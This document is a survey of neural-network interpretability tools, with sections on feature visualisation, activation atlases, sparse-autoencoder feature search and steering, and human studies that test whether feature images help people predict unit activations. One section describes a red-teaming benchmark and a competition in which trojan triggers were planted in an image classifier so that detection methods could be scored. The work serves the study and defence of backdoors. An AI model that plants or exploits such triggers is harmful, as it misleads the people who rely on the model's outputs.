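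| NeuroCartography | GoogLeNet | 1.2 million ImageNet photographs | Real image patches |

### CNNVis: packing neurons into rectangles

Each neuron has one activation for each of the 50,000 training photographs. CNNVis averages these activations by class, which gives ten numbers per neuron, then uses a standard clustering program to group neurons with similar averages within each layer. CNNVis also merges neighbouring layers into blocks, which the analyst can expand.

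CNNVis shows each cluster as a large rectangle filled with image patches, one for each neuron. A patch's size represents the neuron's importance, measured for instance by its average activation or its contribution to the final result. Packing rectangles of different sizes into the smallest possible area is hard. According to Liu and colleagues, a leading algorithm packed 15 rectangles in less than a tenth of a second but needed more than an hour for 25. CNNVis therefore splits large clusters into smaller ones and packs each separately.

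The analyst can switch from the patches to a coloured table with one row per neuron and one column per class. Similar rows are next to each other, so groups of neurons that respond to the same classes appear as blocks of colour.

Drawing the connections is harder still, since a large network has millions. CNNVis averages the positive and negative weights between two clusters separately, because 0.8 and −0.8 would otherwise average to zero. It then bundles connections of similar strength. If three clusters in one layer connect strongly to the same four clusters in the next, it replaces the 12 separate lines with seven that meet at a junction.

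The analyst can also correct the clustering. One expert noticed that a cluster of stripe detectors included a neuron that detects a patch of colour, and dragged it to a more suitable cluster. He then looked at a version of the network with four times as many neurons per layer. Several neurons in its early layers had almost the same feature and, according to the table, similar activations, so he concluded that some were redundant. Nobody removed these neurons to check, but the original, narrower network made slightly fewer errors (11.3% against 12.3%).

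### Summit: one class as a graph

Summit starts from a class and looks for the channels that the network uses most when it processes photographs of that class.

For each photograph, Summit takes every channel's highest activation at any position and converts these values into shares of the layer's total. It then keeps the strongest channels until their shares add up to 3%. In a layer with 500 channels the average share is 0.2%, so a few very active channels can be enough. A channel's score for a class is the number of photographs in that class for which Summit kept the channel.

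Summit measures connections in a similar way. To find how strongly an earlier channel influences a later one, it applies the part of the later channel's filter that corresponds to the earlier channel to that channel's activations, and takes the highest result. For each photograph, it records the five strongest influences on each later channel. Adding these up over all the photographs in a class gives a network of channels with weighted connections.

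This network is still too large to read, with a few hundred thousand connections. Summit reduces it with Personalized PageRank, a variant of the method Google developed to rank web pages. It scores each channel by how often a random walk through the network visits it. The walk usually follows strong connections, but sometimes jumps back to a channel that is often active for the class. In each layer, Summit keeps the highest-scoring channels until they account for 7.5% of the layer's total score.

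The result is a graph with one row per layer and the last layer at the top. Each channel appears as its computed image, which is larger if the channel was among the strongest for more photographs. Hovering over an image shows ten real patches that excite the channel most, along with four more computed images that the search forced to differ. A slider hides the less important channels. A separate map places each of the 1,000 classes near others that use similar channels.

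For example, GoogLeNet accurately classifies tench, a yellow-brown freshwater fish, but in the early layers of the graph Hohman and colleagues found many detectors for fingers, hands and people, and none for fish. The first detectors for fish and scales appeared in the sixth of the nine layers, and these responded only to the body, not to eyes or fins. One later channel seemed to detect hands holding a fish. When they looked at the training photographs, most showed a person holding up the fish.

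They then looked at the lionfish, which people seldom hold because its spines are venomous. Its graph had no detectors for people, only detectors for stripes, quills and, near the end, an orange fish in water.

Hohman and colleagues conclude that the network uses people to recognise tench, which is plausible. The graph shows that hand detectors are active in these photographs and pass on strong signals, but it ends at the last of the nine layers, before the tench output, so it doesn't measure how much those detectors raise the tench score. The computed dumbbells with arms attached were more direct evidence of this kind, because the search that produced them maximised the class score itself. Testing the network on photographs of tench without hands would help to show whether it relies on people.

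High activation can also be uninformative. Five channels, including one that responded to the image frame, were strongly active whatever the photograph showed. They had looked important for many classes, so Hohman and colleagues removed them and recomputed all the graphs.

### Activation atlases: mapping combinations of neurons

Carter and colleagues argue that networks rarely use neurons in isolation, so a display should show the combinations that actually occur. Their method is:

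1. Run a million photographs through the network.
2. For each photograph, pick one position at random and record the activations of all the channels there, perhaps 512 numbers.
3. Arrange the million lists on a flat map with UMAP, a program that tries to keep similar lists close together.
4. Lay a grid over the map and average the lists in each cell.
5. Compute an image for each average, and draw it in the cell.

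The fifth step needs a slight change to activation maximisation. If *v* is the average and *h* the activations that the image produces, the search maximises

(*h* · *v*) × (cosine of the angle between *h* and *v*)ⁿ

Without the cosine, a search can succeed by exciting a few neurons very strongly. Suppose *v* is (0.6, 0.8). The activations (5, 0) give *h* · *v* = 3, while (1.5, 2), which are exactly proportional to *v*, give only 2.5. With *n* = 1, the scores become 1.8 and 2.5, so the proportional activations score higher.

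In a middle layer, the atlas has animal heads in one corner, then fur, legs and the ground under the feet, which gradually turns into beaches and open water. Sand and water are still separate in this layer, but by the last layer one picture combines them and supports the class "sandbar". Each cell has a label for the class it supports most, estimated from the gradient.

An analyst can also fade out everything that doesn't support a chosen class. For "fireboat", the features that remain in a fairly late layer are windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so the cranes and water presumably help to distinguish the two classes.

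Carter and colleagues used such comparisons to predict mistakes. One of the cells that favour "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like a baseball, apparently because red stitching resembles teeth and a pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the photograph as a great white shark. In a larger test, they tried several kinds of patch, each on 1,000 training photographs, and the network made the predicted mistake about two times in five. This is better evidence than the map alone because the prediction could have failed, but they chose the comparisons by hand and tested only one network.

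### NeuroCartography: neurons that detect the same thing

Several GoogLeNet channels detect dog faces. Park and colleagues wanted to find such groups without comparing every pair, and did it in two stages.

The first stage takes the 200 photographs that excite each channel most. The similarity *s* of two channels is the intersection over union (IoU) of their sets. If they share 100 photographs, *s* is 100/300, or about 0.33. Instead of calculating *s* for every pair, the program gives each set short random codes that are more likely to match when the sets are similar. Two channels fall into the same group with probability

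1 − (1 − *s*³)²⁰⁰⁰

Channels that share 36 of their 200 photographs (*s* = 0.10) are grouped together about 86% of the time, and those that share ten only 3% of the time. The first stage can therefore group channels that have only a modest overlap. It could put car detectors and road detectors together, since cars and roads appear in the same photographs.

The second stage compares where in a photograph each channel is active, using the same kind of random codes with stricter settings. For any one photograph, channels whose active areas overlap by 90% match 99% of the time, and those that overlap by 50% almost never match. This should separate car detectors from road detectors. However, two channels need to match on only one of up to 100 photographs to be grouped, so an unusual photograph can still join different detectors. The second stage also separated curve detectors for different orientations,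 which the first had grouped.

NeuroCartography draws a graph of these clusters for each class, much as Summit does for single channels. Next to the graph is a map of all the channels, which uses a different measure of closeness. Channels are near each other on the map if they are often active for the same photographs, so a channel that detects dogs' faces should be near one that detects dogs' tails.

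Channels that are clustered together in the graph can be far apart on the map. In the Maltese dog graph, for example, the dog-face cluster included one channel that was far from the others on the map and close to channels for furry heads and bodies. Watermark detectors were by themselves in a remote corner of the map, presumably because a watermark can appear on a photograph of anything.

Analysts can also switch a cluster on by hand. The program sets the cluster's activations to 1 at every position and passes them through the later layers, without using a photograph. This shows which later clusters the weights connect it to, but a photograph is unlikely to activate only one cluster, such as the one for dog faces, at every position.

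To test the clusters, Park and colleagues showed 244 online workers sets of six channels, each represented by image patches. Most sets contained five channels from one cluster and one intruder. Workers wrongly included the intruder in 11.8% of cases for NeuroCartography's clusters and 6.1% for hand-picked clusters. With six random channels, the corresponding error rate was 30.6%. Workers also described the same cluster in fairly similar words.

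The automatic clusters clearly make sense to people, but this is partly a result of the method. Channels in a cluster share many of their top photographs, so their patches may well look alike. The test doesn't show whether the channels also respond alike to photographs that excite them less.

### What grouping hides

Averages can make different neurons look the same. Suppose half of the truck photographs show the front of the truck and half show the side. Neuron A has an activation of 10 for the front and 0 for the side, and neuron B has the reverse. Both average 5 for trucks, so CNNVis would not distinguish them on that class, although they never respond to the same photograph.

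An activation atlas averages the activations in each cell, which can blend features or lose them. If a cell contains equal numbers of the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), its picture represents (0.5, 0.5), a combination that none of the photographs produced. If 99 activations represent fur and one represents a ball, the picture won't show the ball. Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen cell size can hide important features, and some of their displays switch to smaller cells as the viewer zooms in. They also tried clustering the activations directly, which keeps each average close to real activations, but thought the pictures looked worse.

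Any method that gives each neuron a single place handles polysemantic neurons poorly. Park and colleagues acknowledge that NeuroCartography can't split a neuron that responds to both cats and cars between those two groups.

Flat maps distort distances as well. Take four inputs, each of which excites a different one of four neurons:

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1)

Four points can all be equally far from one another in a space with three or more dimensions, but on a flat map only three can. If the four are placed at the corners of a square, the diagonal pairs look 41% further apart than the others, even though all the original distances are equal. The problem is much worse with 512 neurons. UMAP deals with it by giving priority to near neighbours, so a wide gap between two regions of the map is weak evidence that their features are very different.

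Carter and colleagues point out that another mapping program, or other settings, can give their atlas a different layout. They traced paths across the finished atlas, for example from one person to a crowd, but don't know what these paths look like in the original activations.

Positions also can't be compared between maps. The same feature may appear in unrelated places on the maps of two layers of the same network, or of two slightly different networks. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) points out a similar limit in NeuroCartography, whose clusters depend on the layer. To compare networks, *CAN* (2024) arranges the neurons of each one under a shared hierarchy of concepts.

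### How other systems display features

Feature displays usually play a smaller role in analysts' tools than they do in these four systems. Of the 67 systems that La Rosa and colleagues surveyed, 22 show learned features. They mostly use real patches or computed images for image data and word clouds for text, where a word's size can indicate how strongly it is associated with a unit. Many systems show these only in a pop-up or side panel, as a secondary tool for checking what a network has learned.

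The survey also found that 17 of the 22 let users explore but not edit the input or the network. None was designed for people without a background in deep learning.

Almost all of these tools start from a trained network, and only a couple show how features develop during training. CNNVis can examine a snapshot taken during training. One expert used it on a training run that had stalled. The feature pictures were of little use because the network had learned so little, but the connections showed that most weights were negative, and the coloured table showed whole clusters with zero activation for every class. He added a step that rescales the inputs to each layer's neurons, and the network then trained successfully.

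Sparse autoencoders have since made the scale problem worse, because a dictionary can contain far more features than the layer has neurons. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that people can examine only a small fraction of these features by hand. It presents a map, meant to handle millions of them, that starts with broad groups and divides them into finer ones.

*ConceptViz* (2025) lets the analyst type in a concept and ranks items by how closely their written descriptions match it. Its map combines nearby items into hexagons to reduce clutter. Because the search relies on the descriptions, it may miss an item whose description is wrong.

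*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool for text classifiers that uses rankings and a table of features instead of starting from a map. Its overview includes a chart of how often the features are active, and analysts can look for the features most closely related to the classifier's predictions and errors.

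## What analysts do with feature displays

Analysts use feature displays to understand what a network has learned, to trace its mistakes and to find problems in its training. Most published accounts of this work come from the people who built the displays and typically follow one expert through one example.

### Understanding a text model

*Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presented RNNVis, a system for visualising recurrent networks. These networks process a text one word at a time and update a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each word. Each number is the activation of one neuron and lies between −1 and 1.

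RNNVis measures how much each word changes a neuron's activation. Suppose "worst" occurs twice in a set of reviews. The activation goes from 0.1 to −0.5 the first time and from 0.3 to −0.1 the second time. The changes are −0.6 and −0.4, so the neuron's average response to "worst" is −0.5. RNNVis takes an average because the change also depends on the words that came before.

The program then groups neurons with the words they respond to. It draws each group of neurons as a block of small squares linked to word clouds.

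In one case, an expert studied a network with 50 neurons that sorted Yelp restaurant reviews into positive and negative. The expert asked for two groups of neurons. One group responded positively to a word cloud of negative words such as "never" and "not", and the other to a word cloud of positive words such as "love", "awesome" and "helpful".

The expert also compared "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" with a version that put the complaint first. At the word "though", the neurons linked to negative words changed much more when the praise came first. Ming and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned to treat the same word differently depending on context. But the network had processed only the first half of the sentence by then, so the neurons may have changed more because they had more room to change after praise than after a complaint.

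### Checking what a network has learned

The word clouds in the same display did not include "bad" or "worst", although both words appeared in the reviews. The expert suspected that the network handled positive and negative reviews unequally, and the data turned out to have about three positive reviews for every negative one.

After the researchers balanced the data and retrained the network, "bad", "worst" and "rude" appeared in the negative word cloud, and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%. The display prompted a useful question, although counting the labels would also have revealed the imbalance.

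Analysts can also look for such problems in the training process, as an expert did with CNNVis when a training run stalled. La Rosa and colleagues list DeepEyes among the systems that use learned features for this purpose. They also describe a system that shows how neurons change from one pass through the training data to the next.

### Tracing a misclassification

When a network misclassifies an adversarial example, a feature display can help analysts find where the processing went wrong. BLUFF shows only the neurons and connections whose behaviour changes significantly when a photograph is altered. In an example that La Rosa and colleagues reproduce, a network classifies an altered giant panda as an armadillo. The analyst can point to any of the affected neurons to see the real and computed images that excite it most.

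Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) built a similar system called AEVis, described in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They didn't want to select the most active channels, because these can be irrelevant to the prediction. In a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog with a ball, for example, the most active channel detected the ball.

AEVis instead looks in each layer for a small set of channels *S* that would leave the prediction almost unchanged if the layer's other channels were switched off. It minimises

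(*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*; *S*))² + *λ*|*S*|²

where *p*(*x*) is the normal prediction, *p*(*x*; *S*) is the prediction with only the channels in *S* active in that layer, and |*S*| is the number of channels in the set.

Testing every possible set of channels would take far too long, so AEVis estimates each channel's contribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the prediction. For example, a ball channel might have an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.001, and so contribute 0.01. A dog-head channel with an activation of 6 and a gradient of 0.05 contributes 0.3, so it matters far more despite being less active.

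One channel that AEVis selected for the sheepdog was puzzling at first, because it responded to white stripes with dark edges. When Liu and colleagues looked at more photographs, they noticed that sheepdogs have a white strip between their dark eyes.

An expert then used the system to find out why a 101-layer network, ResNet-101, classified an altered panda as a guenon monkey:

1. He collected 11 ordinary panda photographs and their 11 altered versions, all of which the network classified as guenons.
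2. He compared the activations for the two sets layer by layer. They were almost identical in the early layers, then clearly diverged at one layer and became steadily less similar after it.
3. At that layer, he looked for the channel whose activation had fallen most. It detected black patches like a panda's ear.
4. In the next layer he examined, a channel that detected panda faces had also become much less active.
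5. To explain the choice of "monkey", he compared the altered panda with real guenons. A channel for monkey faces was highly active in the top right corner of the panda image, where a dark strip ran between two bright ones. Guenon faces have a similar pattern.

A different network, VGG-16, classified the same altered image as a beagle. In that network, a channel that detected a beagle's black nose responded to the panda's black ear.

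Liu and colleagues say the root cause of the first mistake was the network's failure to detect the ears. This is plausible, but the comparison shows only that the ear channel's activation fell before the prediction changed. A stronger test would be to restore the channel's normal activation and see whether the network then recognises the panda.

The study also exposed a problem with image patches, which many displays use to show what a neuron detects. In the top layers of a very deep network, a neuron's activation can depend on a large part of the image, so the patch includes much that has no effect. The patches for one channel could have suggested that it detected whole pandas. Liu and colleagues checked this by covering one 8-by-8-pixel square at a time and measuring how much the activation changed. The squares that affected the activation showed only the panda's head.

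### Searching the features of a language model

An analyst studying a language model often starts with a concept and looks for the features that represent it. Much of the data for this search comes from Neuronpedia, the website that publishes automatic descriptions. *ConceptViz* uses Neuronpedia's data for the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b. Each layer has a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, which makes about 426,000 features in all.

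For each feature, Neuronpedia provides sample texts at several levels of activation and a description that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the top examples. The samples come from 36,864 excerpts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens, so a feature that detects something very rare may have few useful examples or none.

ConceptViz lets the analyst search these features as follows:

1. The analyst enters a concept, and GPT-4o suggests a more precise wording.
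2. A language model converts the query and all the feature descriptions into lists of numbers, so that the program can measure how similar they are.
3. The program finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 descriptions closest to the query. It ranks the layers by how many features each contributes to these three lists, then averages the ranks.
4. The analyst chooses a layer and looks for promising features on a map.
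5. For a chosen feature, the display shows the words it promotes, the words it suppresses, and sample texts.

Analysts also use the display to check the description. It plots each sample text by its rank for activation and for similarity to the description. A text with high activation but low similarity may reveal something the description leaves out, while one with high similarity but low activation may mean the description is too broad.

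One analyst searched for "plant" and found a feature in layer 4 described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". Most of the evidence fitted this description, but one text with high activation and low similarity used "plant" to mean a factory. The analyst concluded that the feature mainly detects the word itself but is also linked to the botanical meaning.

The tool in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) starts from a prepared list of words in categories, finds features similar enough to them, and counts how many of the concepts it finds in each layer. The paper also warns that many sparse-autoencoder features are polysemantic or low-quality, so it is doubtful whether displaying them all at once is meaningful.

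Searching for known concepts can't reveal features that nobody thought to look for. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* addresses this with Concept Explorer, a tool that also lets analysts look for families of concepts and for rare features with few neighbours.

### Testing a suspected meaning

Once an analyst has an idea of what a feature means, ConceptViz offers two ways to test it. The analyst can enter new text and see the feature's activation for each token, or change the feature's strength while the model writes. The second method, called steering, adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the layer's activations:

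*h* ← *h* + *s* × *d*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *d* is the feature's direction and *s* is the strength. If *h* is (1, 0), *d* is (0.6, 0.8) and *s* is 5, the new activations are (4, 4). A negative strength suppresses the feature.

For the plant feature, the analyst gave the model the start of a sentence about walking into a beautiful garden. With a positive steering strength, the model wrote about plants and used botanical words. Without steering, it still wrote about the garden but mentioned fewer plants. With a negative strength, it wrote more about the surroundings and emotions.

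This is evidence that the direction affects what the model writes about. But it doesn't show whether the feature represents the word "plant" or the idea of vegetation, because a garden prompt already favours the botanical meaning. A prompt about a car factory would be a better test.

In another case, an analyst found a feature described as "references to superhero characters and their narratives". It responded strongly to superhero names, and steering with the feature made the model complete "My favorite hero is" with names such as Dr. Strange. The analyst then looked for other features active on "Superman" and "Batman". The texts that activated one of them most strongly were about unrelated subjects. Another responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend.

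The analyst concluded that the second of these features was specific to entertainment franchises and that the original feature represented heroes in general. The tests support the conclusion about franchises better than the one about heroes. To show that the original feature covers heroes in general, the analyst would need to test it on Hercules and Sun Wukong too.

### Case studies and user ratings

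These cases show that an analyst can reach a plausible explanation with a display. They give little idea of how often analysts succeed, how often they are wrong, or whether a simpler tool would have worked as well. The experts were also closely involved in the designs. The two who worked on RNNVis were co-authors of its paper, and the two who tested AEVis had helped set its requirements and commented on its prototypes.

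Ming and colleagues also interviewed four other experts, who used RNNVis to compare the review classifiers trained on unbalanced and balanced data. All four correctly guessed which was more accurate, which would happen by chance one time in 16. However, the difference was unusually easy to see, because the weaker network lacked obvious negative words.

In an evaluation of ConceptViz, 12 computer science students with some knowledge of sparse autoencoders looked for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", then explored a subject of their choice. Their average ratings for the system's usefulness and ease of use ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 on a five-point scale. The study didn't compare ConceptViz with another tool, and high ratings can't show that the participants understood the features correctly.

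### A controlled test with planted faults

To measure how useful feature displays are, researchers need a problem with a known answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a fault that makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a certain trigger is present. The researchers then tested whether computed images helped people identify the trojans.

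The researchers planted the faults by altering a small share of the photographs in ImageNet or their labels, then training a ResNet-50 on the dataset for two more passes. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
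| A style applied to the whole photograph | The texture of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An object that occurs naturally in the photograph | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

Some of the pasted pictures and styles worked only on photographs of one class. For instance, pasting in a strawberry made the network classify a photograph as "goose" only when the photograph showed a red wolf.

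Casper and colleagues compared nine methods that compute or assemble images without access to photographs containing the trigger. Four were forms of feature visualisation. Two of these maximised the output neuron for the wrong answer, and the other two maximised ten neurons in the layer before it. Within each pair, the methods differed in how they represented the image. The researchers chose the ten neurons by doubling each neuron's activation in turn and keeping those that most raised the score for the wrong answer.

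The other five methods searched for a patch that would cause the wrong answer when added to other photographs. Two used an image generator to make the patches. Another, SNAFUE, started with computed patches and then looked for natural images that produced similar activations in the network.

For each fault, each method produced 100 images, and participants saw the ten that scored best in the search. They then chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The 1,000 participants were in ten groups. Nine groups each saw one method's images, and the tenth saw the images from all nine methods.

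On average, no single method led to the correct answer more than half the time. The two generator methods and SNAFUE did best, along with the method that maximised the output neuron using a small network to produce the image from pixel coordinates. Neither form of feature visualisation that searched in Fourier space was convincingly successful.

Images of inner neurons helped less than images of the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger using several neurons together, and that many of the inner neurons' features have little to do with the fault. This is a problem for analysts trying to diagnose a network by looking at its neurons one by one.

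Participants who saw the images from all nine methods did best overall, but the advantage was too small to rule out chance. Nobody did well on the style triggers with any method.

The researchers also tested 16 attribution methods, giving them photographs that contained the pasted triggers. Most struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector. Feature visualisation and the other methods that compute images had an advantage in this setting because they did not need photographs containing the trigger.

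For any one fault, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points between two groups of 100 people could easily be due to chance. The test also used only 12 faults, and its multiple-choice format may have affected the results. Real faults may be harder to find, because planted faults tend to create a strong association between the trigger and the wrong answer. The methods were set up to investigate a known wrong answer, whereas an analyst with an unfamiliar network would have to find one first.

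Participants saw only a fixed set of images and couldn't zoom in, compare neurons or test an idea on the network. The results are good evidence about how informative the images are, but they don't measure the value of interactive analysis.

### Later results on the same faults

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a contest based on this test. One challenge was to beat the previous best success rate of 49%. An entry called RFLA-Gen2 set a new record by training an image generator to produce patches that make the network output the wrong class but don't resemble that class.

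The other challenge was to identify four secret triggers by any method. The triggers, with the labels they made the network output, were a spoon ("lawn mower"), a carrot ("drum"), a chair ("coho salmon") and a potted plant ("punching bag"). This challenge received five entries.

| Entry | What it produces | Triggers identified | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Natural images that act as triggers | 1 of 4 | Barrel, white dog, boxing gloves |
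| Prototype Generation | Computed images for the output neuron | 3 of 4 | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Computed patches, redrawn by a diffusion model | 3 of 4 | Basket |
| TextCAVs | A ranked list of words | 4 of 4 | None |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Patches from an image generator | 4 of 4 | None |

Prototype Generation is the closest of these to ordinary feature visualisation. It changes the pixels directly, uses random transformations and only weak penalties, and rewards variety among the images. Its developers changed the objective because maximising the class score alone tended to hide the trigger behind the normal features of the class. For example, an image can score highly for "drum" by showing drums, without the carrot that acts as the trigger. Some of their images still had this problem after the change.

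Three of its four guesses were right, which is encouraging because the 2023 participants had trouble with computed images of output neurons. But the entrants were specialists who could use any method, so their results are not directly comparable with those of online participants choosing from a list.

TextCAVs uses CLIP, the network trained to match images with text, to turn a word into a direction in the classifier's activations. It then measures how quickly the class score rises in that direction, without producing any images. An analyst can test a new word as soon as they think of it. According to *TextCAVs* (2024), the method came third in the competition.

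TextCAVs picks out the triggers automatically by comparing the faulty network with an ordinary one trained on the same classes. If the score for "drum" is sensitive to both "drumstick" and "carrot" in the faulty network, but only to "drumstick" in the ordinary one, then "carrot" is the likely trigger. RFLA-Gen2 also uses differences between faulty and normal networks. This works well for planted faults, but a fault that comes from the training data may be in both networks, and the comparison would then miss it.

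Between them, the two studies found methods that helped people identify every pasted picture and every natural object, but the style triggers remained difficult to identify. Casper and colleagues suggest that current methods may not show these triggers clearly, or that online participants may not recognise them.

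## Can people predict what a unit will respond to?

In the planted-fault benchmark, people used pictures to work out why a network gave a wrong answer. A more basic test measures whether people who have seen pictures of a unit's feature can predict which new photographs will activate the unit. Researchers introduced such a test in 2020, and several larger studies have used it since. In May 2026, Colin and colleagues showed that people can score above chance on it without knowing what the unit detects.

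### The forced-choice task

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested channels of Inception V1, another name for GoogLeNet. A trial works like this:

1. The participant sees nine images that strongly excite a channel on one side of the screen, and nine that give it very low activations on the other. All 18 are computed images, or all 18 are photographs.
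2. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the channel's range of activations.
3. The participant picks the photograph that they think excites the channel and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The screen shows the right answer.

Guessing would be right half the time. The new photographs come from the extremes to make the task as easy as possible, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

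The computed images came from the method in *Feature Visualization*, including its term that forces the images to differ from one another. Ten people who knew about convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. The second had 23 participants, 13 of them without such knowledge. It covered 80 channels and varied how many images people saw.

| Images shown | Correct with computed images | Correct with photographs |
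|---|---|---|
| Nine high and nine low (first experiment) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine high and nine low (second experiment) | 72% | 91% |
| One high, none low (second experiment) | 65% | 73% |

Participants in the first experiment performed close to chance without any of these images, so the computed images clearly helped. But photographs helped more, and people used them more easily. In that experiment, participants gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more often very confident.

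Experts and lay people did about equally well, although a study of 23 people could miss a modest difference. Participants also did about as well on channels picked at random as on channels the researchers chose because they looked easy to interpret.

Borowski and colleagues included photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped participants more than the synthetic images did. The researchers were also often surprised that participants found the right answer, because some sets of images had no obvious common theme.

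### Why photographs might have an unfair advantage

The new images in the test are also photographs. Suppose a channel responds to ladybugs, and the photographs that activate it most all show a ladybug on a leaf. The new photograph probably has a leaf as well, so a participant who thinks the channel detects leaves will still choose correctly. A computed image without a leaf shows more accurately what causes the activation, but participants don't need that information for this task.

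Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to explain how units behave on natural inputs. That is reasonable if someone only wants to predict activations for ordinary photographs. But an experiment on natural inputs doesn't test Olah and colleagues' main argument for computing images, which is that computed images separate the cause of an activation from whatever accompanies it.

### Covering part of a photograph

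Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that argument. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a GoogLeNet channel and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each with a plain colour. They placed the square where it reduced the channel's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more.

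For the ladybug channel, one square might cover the beetle and the other a leaf. Computed images should have an advantage here if they show only the beetle.

The experiments involved 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. Each of five groups of 50 crowd workers saw a different kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Computed images | 67–68% |
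| Photographs, photographs blurred except for the most important patch, or a mixture of photographs and computed images | 66–67% |

The groups that saw images all did significantly better than the group that saw none, but did not differ significantly from one another. Someone who always chose the copy with the main object still visible would have been right 63% of the time. The two researchers, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers.

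This is fairly strong evidence against a large causal advantage for these computed images, though a small one could still exist. The square had a fixed size and shape, so it could not always cover exactly the part that mattered, and scores for most channels were only slightly above chance with any kind of image.

Better computed images may help more. In 2023, Fel and colleagues repeated the test with 174 participants, using output neurons of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. People who saw MACO's images did significantly better than people who saw images from a Fourier search, which gave no significant improvement over seeing no images. Adding MACO's transparency map made no significant difference. No group saw photographs, so it's unclear from this experiment whether MACO's images help as much as photographs do. In a separate option-based test by Görgün and colleagues, VITAL's images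 helped people most.

### Nine networks and harder photographs

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and later networks might be easier or harder to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) therefore ran the original forced-choice task on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

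With photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets helped, and people did slightly worse on ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer than on GoogLeNet.

Computed images helped people less than photographs did for all seven networks tested with both. Zimmermann and colleagues made no computed images for the two vision transformers because they didn't trust the available method. Computed images helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, but photographs still helped far more.

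The settings for each unit ensured that its computed images excited it at least as strongly as the best photographs did, so the images were not simply failed searches. A picture can therefore meet the mathematical definition of activation maximisation and still be less informative to people than a photograph.

Participants also had trouble judging when to trust computed images. Confident answers were more often correct than less confident ones for almost every network when participants saw photographs, but for at most two networks when they saw computed images.

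For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder. People had to recognise a photograph near the 99th percentile of activation instead of the one with the highest activation. In a training set of 1.28 million photographs, roughly 12,800 activate the unit more strongly than that. Scores with photographs fell sharply, and scores with computed images fell close to chance.

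Showing people the extremes and then testing them on something milder could be unfair if the unit responds to different things at different strengths. Zimmermann and colleagues think this is unlikely because the activations they examined tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. But a neuron that responds strongly to snow and less strongly to dogs could also have a smooth distribution. Either way, people who had seen only the extremes had not learned enough to predict activations that were still unusually high.

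### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues had a program choose whichever new photograph looked more like one of the nine high-activation photographs, with visual similarity measured by a separate network. Its choices matched people's fairly well for early layers of a ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance), but less well for later layers.

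Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, published an improved version in 2024, the Machine Interpretability Score. It uses DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on human judgements. Let *q*⁺ be the new photograph that excites the unit and *q*⁻ the one that doesn't, and let *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ be the sets of high-activation and low-activation images. If *s* is the average similarity between a photograph and a set, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

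*p* = *σ*(*α* × {[*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)] − [*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻)]})

where *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*t*)) turns any number into a probability and *α* controls how confident the program is. For example:

| New photograph | Similarity to high-activation images | Similarity to low-activation images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q*⁺ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| *q*⁻ | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

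The differences are 0.4 apart. If *α* is 5, the probability is *σ*(2), or 88%. A unit's score is the average over 20 such trials.

The scores correlated with human scores at 0.80 for single units and 0.98 for network averages. Noise in the human data limited the expected correlation for single units to about 0.82.

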